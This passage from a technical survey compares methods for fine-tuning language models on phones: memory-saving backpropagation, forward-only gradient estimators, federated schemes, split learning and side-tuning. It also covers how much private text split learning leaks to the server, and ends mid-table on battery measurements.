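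Compression loses some information, so FedHybrid's gradients are no longer exact, but more phones can take part in training. BERT, an early Transformer language model, needed over 10 GB of memory to train with batches of eight texts, which excluded more than 70% of the simulated phones. Accuracy at sorting news articles fell by 14% compared with a hypothetical population in which every phone had enough memory. The model reached 77% accuracy with a standard method for choosing clients plus recomputation alone, and 87% with FedHybrid. Tam and colleagues measured local training on seven real phone models, then scaled the times to other chips and simulated the population of 2,040 clients on a GPU server, so the accuracy gain comes from simulation rather than from training across real phones.

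### Long texts

At 16,000 tokens, activations take more memory than everything else. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SMELL* that training an adapter for LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, would take 145 GB at that length. Their method, from November 2026, reduces this to 27.5 GB, but it replaces exact backpropagation with a gradient estimate from forward passes alone. In the upper layers, it also computes attention for only 40% of the text, in blocks of 64 tokens that a small predictor rates as important.

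Most of the memory saving comes from abandoning the backward pass. An existing forward-only method already needed just 31.7 GB at 16,000 tokens. Dropping tokens removed a further 13%, but it also made the model less accurate. In a test on classifying scientific papers with a much smaller model, the full system got 47.8% right, compared with 52.0% for forward-only training on the whole text.

Xu and colleagues simulated 30 devices one after another instead of running any of this on phones, and allowed each device up to 40 GB. They kept LLaMA's weights at 16 bits, which take about 13.5 GB. Storing them at 4 bits would save roughly 10 GB, but a 16,000-token step would still need about three times the memory the iPhone allows. A 350-million-parameter model needed only 2.2 GB at that length, which a phone could supply.

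### What still does not fit

Once checkpoints and on-demand weights have reduced the memory used by the blocks, the output layer takes up a larger share. With checkpointing, SmolLM3's memory use grows by about 2.3 MB for each additional token. The checkpoints and the inside of one block explain only about 0.6 MB of that, and much of the rest is probably the table of scores for the whole vocabulary and its gradient. Song and Tang found that the output layer was also the slowest part of the step. They suggest either fusing the layer with the loss calculation, which would avoid storing the full table, or scoring only a sample of the vocabulary, which would make the gradient approximate. They left both for later work.

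Text length also still limits training below 16,000 tokens. With MeBP, the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 9 seconds per step at 256 tokens and 34 seconds at 1,024, and its memory use more than doubled. Song and Tang therefore recommend short texts such as messages, brief emails and instructions to an assistant. In *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to adapter methods in general, because many of them keep intermediate results for every token. To reduce this, they compress the text's length inside the adapter.

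The larger restriction is that all the billion-parameter results come from training adapters. Geng and colleagues report training only one model in full on a phone, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Loading weights from storage works well for MeBP because the phone only has to read the frozen weights, not write them back. In full training with Adam, a 3-billion-parameter model has 36 GB of master weights and running averages, and every step changes all of them. Tam and colleagues put the top speeds of UFS 3.1, a common type of phone storage, at 2.1 GB per second for reading and 1.2 GB per second for writing. At those speeds, reading and writing the 36 GB would add 47 seconds to each step, and a thousand steps would write 36 terabytes to the phone's flash memory.

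## Training without backpropagation

Checkpointing and on-demand weights reduce the memory that the backward pass needs. Some researchers have tried to train without a backward pass. The phone then doesn't need to store or recompute activations, so a training step takes about as much memory as running the model.

Without backpropagation, the phone no longer gets a gradient, which has one value for every trained parameter. A forward pass gives it only the loss, a single number. Forward-only methods therefore make random changes to the parameters and measure whether the loss goes up or down.

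### Two estimates of the gradient

Let $\theta$ be the $d$ trained parameters and $g$ the true gradient. The program draws a random direction $v$, which consists of $d$ independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and measures how steeply the loss rises along it. That slope is the dot product $g \cdot v$. The estimate, known as the forward gradient, is the slope times the direction:

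$$\hat g = (g \cdot v)\,v$$

If moving along $v$ raises the loss, the training step moves the parameters the opposite way, and a steeper slope means a larger step.

Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, computed the slope with forward-mode automatic differentiation. Along with each layer's output, the program calculates how fast that output would change if all the parameters moved along $v$. It needs only the previous layer's rate of change to do this, and the loss's rate of change is $g \cdot v$.

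Zeroth-order methods find the slope from two ordinary forward passes, with the parameters shifted slightly in each direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta + \varepsilon v) - f(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}\,v$$

Here $f$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the estimate approaches the forward gradient, but if $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors become larger than the difference between the two losses. Any software or chip that can run the model can compute this estimate.

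### How noisy the estimates are

On average, the forward gradient is correct. The entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so $vv^\top$ averages to the identity matrix, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\,g = g$$

A single estimate is still far off. To see how far, rotate the coordinates so that $g$ points along the first axis, which leaves the distribution of $v$ unchanged. Then $g \cdot v = \|g\|\,v_1$, and

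$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_1^2\,(v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2)\big] = \|g\|^2\,(3 + d - 1) = (d+2)\,\|g\|^2$$

The 3 is the average of $v_1^4$, and each of the other $d-1$ products averages 1. For an adapter with 15 million parameters, like the one Song and Tang trained for a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimate is typically almost 3,900 times as long as the gradient. Nearly all of that length is noise, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) notes that this problem worsens as networks grow.

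Long, noisy estimates force training to take small steps. If $\ell$ is the strongest curvature of the loss in any direction, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on average by at most

$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2$$

The negative term is progress, and the positive term is the penalty for overshooting. With the exact gradient, the best learning rate is $1/\ell$. With the forward gradient, the penalty is $d+2$ times as large, so the best learning rate and the guaranteed progress per step are both smaller by a factor of $d+2$. In the worst case, the 15-million-parameter adapter would need 15 million times as many steps.

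### MeZO: why it works at all

In practice, zeroth-order training does far better than the worst case. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao et al., 2023) used it to fine-tune models with up to 66 billion parameters. When every parameter is trainable, the random direction $v$ takes up as much memory as the weights, so the paper's method, MeZO, stores only the random seed that generates $v$. MeZO adds $\varepsilon v$ to the weights and measures the loss, subtracts $2\varepsilon v$ and measures again, then restores the weights and applies the update, regenerating $v$ from the seed each time.

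"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" compares its method, MeZO, with full fine-tuning by backpropagation on OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 training examples per task. On 7 of 11 tasks, the best version of MeZO did better than full fine-tuning or came within 1% of it, using a twelfth of the memory. MeZO scored 84.7 on the reading test SQuAD, against 84.9 for full fine-tuning, but 69.6 against 83.9 on CB, which tests inference from a short text. It took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for backpropagation. The backpropagation runs did not use gradient checkpointing, which reduces memory use, so the factor of twelve overstates MeZO's memory advantage over the methods now available on phones.

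Malladi and colleagues argue that MeZO needs only 32 times as many steps, and not billions, because the loss of a pre-trained model curves strongly in only a few directions during fine-tuning. Noise along the flat directions does little harm, so the slowdown depends on the number of curved directions instead of on $d$. Measuring this directly in a large model would have taken too much computation, so they relied on earlier studies of smaller networks. Their argument also assumes that the model has already learned something close to the new task. In their tests, MeZO worked only with prompts that made each task resemble the text the model had seen in pre-training. Neither the argument nor the tests give a reason to expect that forward-only pre-training from random values would work.

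### FwdLLM: many phones and their inference chips

In federated learning, each client can test different directions on its own data. Averaging $n$ independent directions lowers the factor from $d+2$ to $1 + (d+1)/n$. With 15 million parameters and 1,000 clients testing one direction each, the factor is still about 15,000, but that is about a thousandth of its value for one client alone.

Uploads can also shrink to two numbers. If the client and server use the same random-number generator, the server can rebuild the full update from just the seed and the slope. Three systems from 2023 and 2024 combined forward-only training with federated learning before Apple's researchers fitted exact backpropagation for billion-parameter models into about 1 GB of memory.

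*FwdLLM* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) keeps $d$ small by training only adapters or the model's bias terms. Since the gradient changes slowly from round to round, the server also compares candidate directions with the previous round's gradient estimate and sends out only the seeds of those that align best. Keeping a fifth of the candidates made training 2.3 times as fast. As the model improves, the clients' estimates differ more from one another, so the server collects more of them before each update.

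The system was designed for the phone's NPU, a chip that runs neural networks quickly but usually cannot train them. On a Google Pixel 7 Pro, the NPU ran one batch through RoBERTa-large, a 340-million-parameter model, in 0.8 seconds. A training step on the main processor would have taken about 28 seconds, but the phone didn't have enough memory for it.

Xu and colleagues tested four models of 12 to 340 million parameters on three text-classification datasets. They compared FwdLLM with several backpropagation methods, of which FedAdapter was usually the fastest. With the NPU, FwdLLM reached the target accuracy sooner than FedAdapter in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. FedAdapter could use only the main processor, and when FwdLLM ran there too, it was slower than FedAdapter in ten of the twelve, so most of its speed-up came from the NPU.

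They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, stored at 4 bits per parameter, to classify news articles. This took 4.0 GB of memory, roughly the background limit of a 12 GB phone under Android 17. Accuracy reached 85.8%, against 87.8% for centralised backpropagation at the same precision. They estimated the run would take 0.19 hours with about a thousand phones working at once. The actual training ran on servers with A100 GPUs, and the phone times came from measurements on the Pixel. The NPU could not run LLaMA, so they extrapolated LLaMA's NPU time from smaller models.

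FwdLLM made better use of large cohorts than backpropagation did. In one test, going from 1 to 500 clients cut its training time from 564 minutes to 10, while backpropagation stopped getting faster beyond 5 clients. But 500 phones working for 10 minutes do almost nine times as much total work as one phone working for 564 minutes, and that work drains users' batteries.

### SPRY: part of the adapter for each client

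In *Thinking Forward* (2024), Panchal, Parikh and colleagues further reduced the number of parameters each client trains. In their system, SPRY, the server assigns each client some of the adapter's layers, so that together the clients cover the whole adapter. Each client changes only its assigned layers, computes the slope by forward-mode differentiation, and returns either the updated layers or the slope alone.

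Without this split, RoBERTa-large with 1.15 million trainable parameters did not converge. Malladi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training fewer parameters hardly sped up MeZO. The prompts that MeZO relied on may explain the difference.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with different kinds of data on different clients. The last row is for Llama2-7B and the others are for RoBERTa-large.

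| Task | Best backpropagation | SPRY | Best zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 93.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.1 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.0 | 80.3 | 72.7 |
| Reviews (Yelp) | 90.5 | 85.3 | 71.8 |
| Reading (MultiRC) | 72.5 | 68.7 | 64.6 |

SPRY cut peak memory from 33.9 GB with backpropagation to 6.2 GB for Llama2-7B, using batches of eight texts, and from 76.5 GB to 10.8 GB for OPT-13B, using batches of four. Panchal and colleagues present SPRY as making training feasible on phones, but they took these measurements on server GPUs with simulated clients. Stored activations made up 84% of the memory in the backpropagation run for Llama2-7B, and checkpointing would have removed most of them.

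### FedKSeed: 18 kilobytes per round

A seed and a slope are a small upload, but the phones also need the updated model for the next round. If the server sends the full model, the download is no smaller than with backpropagation. If it sends only the seeds and slopes, each phone has to replay every update made so far by every client. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calculates how long this would take for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After 30 rounds with 50 clients taking 200 steps each, a phone would have 300,000 updates to replay, which would take over 60 hours on an Apple M2 laptop chip.

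Their system, FedKSeed, uses a fixed pool of $K$ seeds, typically 4,096. Updates in the same direction simply add up, so the server only has to keep one running sum $a_j$ per seed. A phone that already has the original model $w^0$ can compute the current one as

$$w = w^0 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j v_j$$

The phone then takes 200 zeroth-order steps, each with a seed from the pool, and returns 200 seed-slope pairs. Traffic per round totals 17,988 bytes: 4,096 sums of 4 bytes each, one 4-byte number that generates the pool, and 200 pairs of 8 bytes each. Sending the full model would take 12.8 GB per round.

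The shared pool of seeds also suits secure aggregation, because the server needs only the total of the slopes for each seed. If every client had its own seed, the server would need each client's slope separately.

FedKSeed can change the model only along 4,096 fixed random directions, but that was enough for instruction tuning. Qin and colleagues split a set of instruction tasks among 738 clients and trained LLaMA-3B for 40 rounds. On unseen tasks, FedKSeed scored 29.8 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, while LoRA with backpropagation scored 28.1 and full federated averaging scored 27.9. A larger pool of directions did not improve results further.

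The FedKSeed experiments ran on GPUs, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed 7.8 GB of memory, more than an iPhone 17 Pro allows one app. Storing the weights at 4 bits would save memory, but FedKSeed updates the weights directly, and rounding would erase most of its small updates.

FedKSeed saves network traffic, but rebuilding the model takes a great deal of local computation. At the laptop speed that Qin and colleagues measured, 4,096 updates would take about 50 minutes. They also report that 1,000 updates used 8% of the laptop's battery, so a rebuild would use about a third of it before any training began. A phone has a much smaller battery and would have to rebuild the model in every round it joined.

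### Backpropagation with the same memory

Song and Tang compared MeZO with MeBP, their method for exact backpropagation with one block in memory at a time. On a server, they trained adapters for five models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 2,048 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. MeZO ran for 100,000 steps and backpropagation for 1,000, but MeZO ended with a higher loss and predicted the next token less accurately for every model. Backpropagation had made most of its visible progress within 100 steps.

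On the iPhone 15 Pro Max, MeZO saved little memory compared with MeBP when Song and Tang gave both the same compressed, on-demand weights. It used 16% less for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (554 MB instead of 662 MB) and at most 7% less for the other four models. A MeZO step on the 3-billion-parameter model was faster, taking 10.3 seconds instead of 18.0. But at those speeds, 100,000 MeZO steps would take twelve days of continuous computation, while 1,000 steps of backpropagation would take five hours and give a better model.

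MeZO might have done somewhat better under other conditions. Song and Tang used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for both methods, whereas MeZO normally uses plain gradient descent. They also tested a single learner rather than a cohort that averages many directions.

In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on server GPUs. All four authors had previously worked on SPRY. They point out that earlier studies had compared forward-only methods with backpropagation that stores every activation, whereas their own comparison used backpropagation with checkpointing. The results below are for adapters on a 4-bit Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The memory and computation figures are for the news task, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

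| Method | News accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Memory (GB) | Total computation (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.5 | 27.3 | – | – |
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 94.2 | 54.3 | 11.7 | 0.65 |
| Forward gradient | 80.5 | 37.7 | 12.2 | 2.07 |
| Zeroth-order | 73.6 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 2.51 |

The forward gradient used slightly more memory than checkpointed backpropagation because it carries a second set of values through the network, which removes the main reason to use it on a phone. Zeroth-order training halved the memory, but at a batch size that ordinary backpropagation could not fit into 48 GB. A phone can process one text at a time, so Song and Tang's much smaller saving is more relevant there.

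Panchal and colleagues also found that AdamW can destabilise forward-gradient training. On GSM8K, the measured slopes grew eight to ten times larger than with plain gradient descent, and some runs failed. This supports the objection to Song and Tang's choice of optimiser, but forward-only training still did clearly worse than backpropagation when Panchal and colleagues tried many other variants.

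### What still speaks for forward passes

*On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) argues for MeZO when memory is fixed. If MeZO needs less memory than backpropagation, the phone can use it to train a larger model, which can end up more accurate than a smaller one trained with backpropagation, given enough time. This argument holds where the only backpropagation software available wastes memory. Compared with MeBP, MeZO would save only enough memory to train a slightly larger model.

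The hardware argument for training without backpropagation was stronger in 2024, when phone NPUs could run a model's forward pass but not its backward pass. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) work around this limit by splitting the training between processors. The NPU runs LoRA's three large multiplications by frozen weights (for the forward pass, the recomputation and the gradient of each layer's input), and the main processor runs the adapter and optimiser. They tested the system on two Qualcomm Snapdragon platforms with four Qwen and Llama models. Forward-only training still has a hardware advantage on phones for which nobody has built such a system.

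FedKSeed's tiny uploads are a real advantage, since a 15-million-parameter adapter takes 30 MB at 16 bits, over a thousand times FedKSeed's traffic for a whole round. But a client could also keep uploads small by computing an exact gradient and sending only the slopes of the loss along a few shared random directions. Qin and colleagues reject an existing seed-based method that uses backpropagation, citing its memory use. That objection is weaker now that a phone can compute an adapter's exact gradient in under 1 GB of memory.

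Better estimators have narrowed the gap with backpropagation only a little. *AGZO* (2026) uses the model's activations to choose more promising directions. Over six language tasks, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% without training, 70.3% with MeZO and 70.9% with AGZO. The paper reports 73.8% for backpropagation, though the six scores it lists average 75.1%. The training ran on a GPU, and only the finished model ran on an NPU. Song and Tang tried three improved zeroth-order methods on their smallest model. All three learned faster than MeZO but fell short of backpropagation, and they typically needed extra forward passes for every step.

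Three 2026 papers study federated training without backpropagation. In *ZorBA*, clients activate different blocks of the model to save memory. *Three Birds, One Stone* aims to reduce traffic, memory use and privacy risk together over wireless networks. *CooperLLM* has a server correct the phones' gradient estimates.

The evidence favours backpropagation for training a language model on users' text wherever a phone can run it. Forward-only training is more competitive on simple classification tasks that the model can almost do already, especially with a large cohort and a slow network. It can also optimize metrics that have no usable gradient, such as accuracy. When Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to train OPT-13B directly on its SQuAD score, the score rose from 46.2 to 78.5. Training on the ordinary loss, which does have a gradient, raised it to 84.7.

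## Training part of the model on the phone and the rest on a server

A phone can now train an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model by exact backpropagation, but it has to run its data through every layer. Four other designs give the phone less work and rely more on the server.

### Slices of the server's model

The phone can train a smaller model that is a slice of the server's model. It receives the slice, trains it on local data as in ordinary federated averaging, and returns the changes. The server matches each phone's changes to the part of the full model they came from and averages them across phones. *Federated Select* (Charles, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2022) lets each client choose the slice that suits its data.

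Choosing which weights to send to a phone is easy when each example uses only a few of them. A model that predicts clicks on adverts may have a billion weights, one for each possible feature, but a single example uses about a hundred. The gradient for the others is zero, so a phone that downloads only those hundred computes exactly the same update as one that downloads the whole model. Similarly, a phone needs only the rows of a word-embedding table for words its owner has typed. A mixture-of-experts model, in which each input activates only a few of many components, can also be divided this way if the phone can determine in advance which components it needs.

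Charles and colleagues tested this by predicting the tags of Stack Overflow posts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Clients that trained only the weights for their own 1,000 most frequent words handled a tenth of the model, and the results were about as good as when clients trained the whole model.

Dense layers have no such structure, because every input uses every weight, and clients picked their slices of these layers at random. On handwritten characters, a convolutional network reached 84.2% accuracy when each client trained a quarter of the filters in its largest layer, against 86.7% with all of them. A fully connected network fell from 74.9% to 50.6% when each client trained a quarter of the neurons in its first layer. Slicing therefore works best for models that phones can already train, such as Google's keyboard models, which have most of their weights in word tables. Billion-parameter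 Transformers have most of theirs in dense layers.

Averaging slices reduces accuracy because training adjusts each neuron to work with the neurons around it. If two phones train the same neuron in different slices, each phone adjusts it to different neighbours, and the average goes back into a full model that no phone has run.

How the server cuts the slices makes a large difference. *HeteroFL* (Diao, Tarokh and Ding, 2020) used five sizes of sub-model, each nested inside the next. A weak phone always gets the same first part of every layer, so the remaining weights are trained only on data from powerful phones. The server's model also can't be larger than the best phone can train.

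*FedRolex* (Alam, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead shifts the slice of the model that each phone trains by one neuron each round. In round $j$, a phone that can train a share $\beta$ of a layer with $K$ neurons receives $\lfloor \beta K \rfloor$ of them, starting from neuron $j$ and wrapping around at the end of the layer. Over many rounds, every kind of phone trains every weight.

They simulated next-word prediction on Stack Overflow with five sizes of client. The language model was a three-layer Transformer with 3 to 4 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. Rolling slices reached 29.2% accuracy, fixed slices 27.2% and random slices 23.5%, while training the full model on every client reached 29.8%. But training the smallest model on every client reached 27.3%, so the full model added only 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, with only two kinds of picture per client,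 rolling slices reached 69.4% and full-size training 75.7%.

Narrowing a pre-trained Transformer may do more harm, because it can disrupt the attention patterns formed in pre-training, as *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026) argues. Removing whole layers leaves the others unchanged. In *Memory-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Layer Pruning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) group the layers by function and keep as many of the most important ones in each group as a phone's memory allows. They report 75% lower peak memory and slightly better accuracy than competing methods. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) instead fine-tunes in developmental stages, with a model that grows during training. The last stage of any such scheme still needs all the layers on the phone, at least for the forward pass.

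Choosing slices by content creates a privacy problem. If a phone requests the rows for certain words, the server learns which words its owner uses. The server could send the whole model and let the phone pick, but then the download would be no smaller. Charles and colleagues suggest preparing all slices in advance and using private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to fetch an entry without revealing which one. They left open how to combine this with secure aggregation and differential privacy. FedRolex avoids the problem because its slices depend on the round and the phone's capacity, not on anyone's data.

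### Splitting the model by layers

In split learning, the phone keeps the first few layers and the server holds the rest. One training step goes like this:

1. The phone runs a text through its own layers and sends the server the resulting activations, one vector per token.
2. The server runs the remaining layers and computes the loss.
3. The server backpropagates as far as the split, updates its own layers, and returns the gradient with respect to the activations.
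4. The phone backpropagates this gradient through its own layers and updates them.

From time to time, the server averages the phones' layers as in federated averaging.

To compute a language model's loss, the server would need every next token, which would reveal the user's text. A U-shaped split avoids this by moving the output layer and the loss back to the phone. Data then crosses the network four times per step instead of twice. The phone must also run the output layer, where memory use peaked in Song and Tang's measurements.

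Each crossing between the phone and the server carries one vector per token. With 1,024 tokens per step and vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers, each crossing transfers 4.2 MB. A U-shaped step has four crossings, so it transfers 17 MB, and a thousand steps transfer 17 GB. In ordinary federated training, an adapter crosses the network only once each way per round.

In *Just Talk Once*, Geng, Chen and Luo (2026) ran split training on three Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory and two small Nvidia Jetson computers with 4 GB. Each device held the first two layers. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, improved from 58.1% to 72.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This took 14 hours and 5.9 GB of traffic. But the phone's share has to stay small. Even for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the word table, output layer and six Transformer blocks were too much for the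 client device.

The paper's own variant, the L-shaped split, moves the loss calculation to the server without sending it the tokens. Instead, the phone uploads the embedding of each next token, its row in the word table. The server then trains its output to match that row more closely than the rows of other recent tokens. This works because many models use the same table for reading and predicting words. For Llama 3.1, the L-shaped split halved the traffic and cut the time to under 8 hours, with almost the same accuracy (72.5%).

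In a one-shot version, the phone runs its data through its layers once, uploads all the resulting activations, and takes no further part in training. The server stores the activations and trains only its own layers on them. The table shows the resources needed to fully fine-tune the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MMLU.

| Version | Total traffic (GB) | Total time (minutes) | Client active (minutes) |
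|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 4.79 | 253 | 241 |
| L-shaped | 4.37 | 167 | 134 |
| One-shot | 0.98 | 46 | 5 |

These times depend far more on the network than on the model. Nearly every U-shaped run took about 148 minutes per GB of activations and gradients, whether the model had 355 million or 8 billion parameters. That is 0.9 megabits per second, a tiny fraction of the Wi-Fi 6 network's capacity, so a better-tuned system might be much faster.

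Other systems save traffic when training passes over the same text several times. *SplitCom* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the similarity between a text's activations from one pass to the next. The later *SplitLite* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sends only a compressed version of the change since the previous pass.

### Forward passes on the phone, learning on the server

*Fed MobiLLM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the backward pass off the phone completely. Each device runs its data once through a frozen on-device language model, then uploads activations from selected layers and the difference between the model's output and the right answer.

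The server uses activations from the phones to train a side network, a smaller network that runs beside the frozen model and takes its activations as input. No gradient has to pass through the frozen model, so the server can store the activations and train on them repeatedly without the phone. Afterwards, the devices download the side network. The devices can use different frozen models because the server samples activations at evenly spaced layers and converts them to a common width.

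The table shows results for RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The last column gives the time a mixture of devices takes to reach 86.5% accuracy.

| Method | Device memory (GB) | Device computation (10¹² operations) | Device traffic (MB) | Accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated LoRA | 1.18 | 395.7 | 31.1 | 86.9 | 49.3 |
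| Split learning with LoRA | 0.54 | 58.3 | 5,437.5 | 87.8 | 777.3 |
| FwdLLM, bias terms only | 0.38 | 391.5 | 16.2 | 87.4 | 30.3 |
| Fed MobiLLM | 0.38 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 88.1 | 5.9 |

Fed MobiLLM was five times as fast as the next best method, but it was less accurate than centralised LoRA, which reached 91.5%. Part of the gap comes from using side networks, which reached only 89.6% even when trained with all the data in one place.

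The traffic figure probably wouldn't apply to training a model that writes text. At 16 bits, the activations from all 12 layers for one 256-token text take 4.7 MB, more than the 1.1 MB in the table, so the devices evidently sent only a small selection of them. That can be enough when each text has a single right answer, as in all of these tests, but next-token training needs a signal at every position.

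Yang and colleagues tested on three kinds of Jetson board with 8 or 16 GB of memory, not on phones. Their largest model, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 3.4 GB for forward passes alone. Apple's block-by-block method trains an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 0.46 GB, although it processes one text at a time and Yang and colleagues processed eight. Memory is therefore no longer a strong reason to choose side-tuning. The saving in computation is still a strong reason, because the phone goes over its data only once.

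### Correcting the phones' gradients from the cloud

In *CooperLLM*, the phones estimate gradients from forward passes alone, and a cloud server helps them test better directions. The cloud fine-tunes its own copy of the model by backpropagation, using public data from the same field. Its stored gradients span a space of $m$ dimensions. At regular intervals, the cloud draws a random direction $u$ from that space and sends it to the phones. Each phone combines it with a random direction $v$ of its own:

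$$h = v\sqrt{\alpha/d} + u\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/m}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\alpha$, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two. The phone measures how its loss changes along $h$ and returns that one number. A second server, nearer the phones, rebuilds the gradient estimates from these numbers and updates the model.

The phone uploads very little, but it has to download the cloud's direction, which is as large as the model. For 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each, that is 3.5 GB, which takes 47 minutes at the 10 megabits per second assumed in the tests. CooperLLM sends the direction layer by layer while the phone computes, which avoids most of the waiting, but the phone still has to download all of it.

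The accuracy results below, in per cent, are for DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | FwdLLM | CooperLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 67.5 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 48.8 | 58.9 | 81.7 |
| Newsgroups (20News) | 14.1 | 51.1 | 60.0 |

CooperLLM also converged 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning. These comparisons are doubtful. The sentiment task has two classes, so 48.8% is no better than guessing, and backpropagation normally does well on it. Every method used a learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for fine-tuning a Transformer by backpropagation and may be why full fine-tuning failed. The paper also doesn't compare CooperLLM with a model trained only on the public data, and that data, rather than the phones, could account for much of the improvement.

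The accuracy tests used models of up to 110 million parameters. Llama-2-7B was used only in tests of memory and delay. By the paper's formula, a phone would need about 14.5 GB to hold that model's weights and the directions for one layer at 16-bit precision.

### What the server can read

The four designs differ most in what they reveal. In the table, the sub-model row describes FedRolex, and the split-learning row covers the U-shaped and L-shaped versions.

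| Design | Phone memory | Traffic | What the server sees | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-models | Enough to train the slice | Slice down and update up, once per round | Updates to the slice, or only their sum with secure aggregation | 3–4 million parameters |
| Split learning | First layers, plus the output layer if U-shaped | 3 or 4 sets of vectors per step | Activations and gradients for every token | 8 billion |
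| Side-tuning | 0.4 GB for 125 million parameters, 3.4 GB for 1.3 billion | Selected activations, once per text | Those activations and the output error | 1.3 billion |
| Cloud correction | About 14.5 GB for 7 billion parameters | One number up per step; model down each round, plus directions at intervals | One loss difference per step | 110 million for accuracy, 7 billion for memory |

Split learning and side-tuning both send activations off the phone, so the usual claim that the server sees only model updates doesn't apply to them. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because the server needs each text's activations separately.

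Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much text an attacker can recover. They split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and gave the attacker the public weights and 32 public passages. The attacker used the passages to learn a rough map from activations back to tokens, then used the map to list candidate tokens at each position. The attacker ran these candidates through the public layers and kept those whose activations best matched the observed ones.

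The attack recovered 94.2% of tokens from activations alone and 97.4% with the returned gradients. The gradients also raised the share of 32-token passages recovered without error from 13.7% to 37.8%. A defence that mixes each activation with a decoy prevented nearly all error-free recoveries, but it left 83 to 91% of tokens readable and raised the model's perplexity by 27 to 32%. These tests used short passages and GPT-2, which is a small model, but *What Does the Server See?* (2026) also describes effective reconstruction on the newer Qwen3 and Falcon3 models.

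With an L-shaped split, reading the text may not even require such an attack. Geng and colleagues found that a token's embedding identifies the token at least 99.5% of the time for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and 94% of the time for Qwen2.5. They measured this to show that embeddings make good training targets, but anyone with the public word table can use the same lookup to read the text. They assume that the server has no access to the table, and suggest that phones could also scramble the embeddings with a secret matrix. They don't address leakage from the activations.

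Side-tuning exposes fewer activations, and it is less clear how much text they reveal. But the uploaded output error can reveal the right answer. If the outputs are probabilities, subtracting the right answer from them leaves a negative number only in that answer's position.

Adding noise to the activations is a common defence for image models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain that it works badly for language models because the server can read the text by running the rest of the model and looking at its next-token predictions. Training is meant to improve those same predictions, so noise strong enough to stop the server from reading the text also stops the model from learning.

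Jin and colleagues instead give each phone two small private networks. The first distorts the activations before upload, and the second repairs what the server sends back. The phone trains the two together on public text, while the server keeps its layers frozen so that they don't adapt to the distorted input. Jin and colleagues report strong protection with a modest loss in quality. Their evidence is that known attacks failed, which doesn't limit how much a better attack could recover.

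## Time, heat and battery over a complete training run

Most phone measurements for billion-parameter models cover single training steps. A complete run takes hundreds or thousands of steps and lasts hours, during which the phone heats up, slows down and drains its battery. Geyko and colleagues were the first to measure complete runs of a multi-billion-parameter model on a phone. They trained adapters for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 at 4 bits per weight on an iPhone 17 Pro.

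Each run personalised the model on one phone, with no averaging across phones. The results therefore show what a single client could contribute to a federated system, but not whether thousands of such clients would produce a good shared model.

The data came from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. The task was to predict a user's star rating of a product from the text of their review. Geyko and colleagues chose five heavy reviewers with 405 to 987 reviews each. A run went over one user's history three times, with a few earlier reviews as context in each step.

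| Reviews | Tokens over three passes (million) | Hours, plugged in | Result on battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 | 1.9 | Finished in 1.7 hours, using 47% of a charge |
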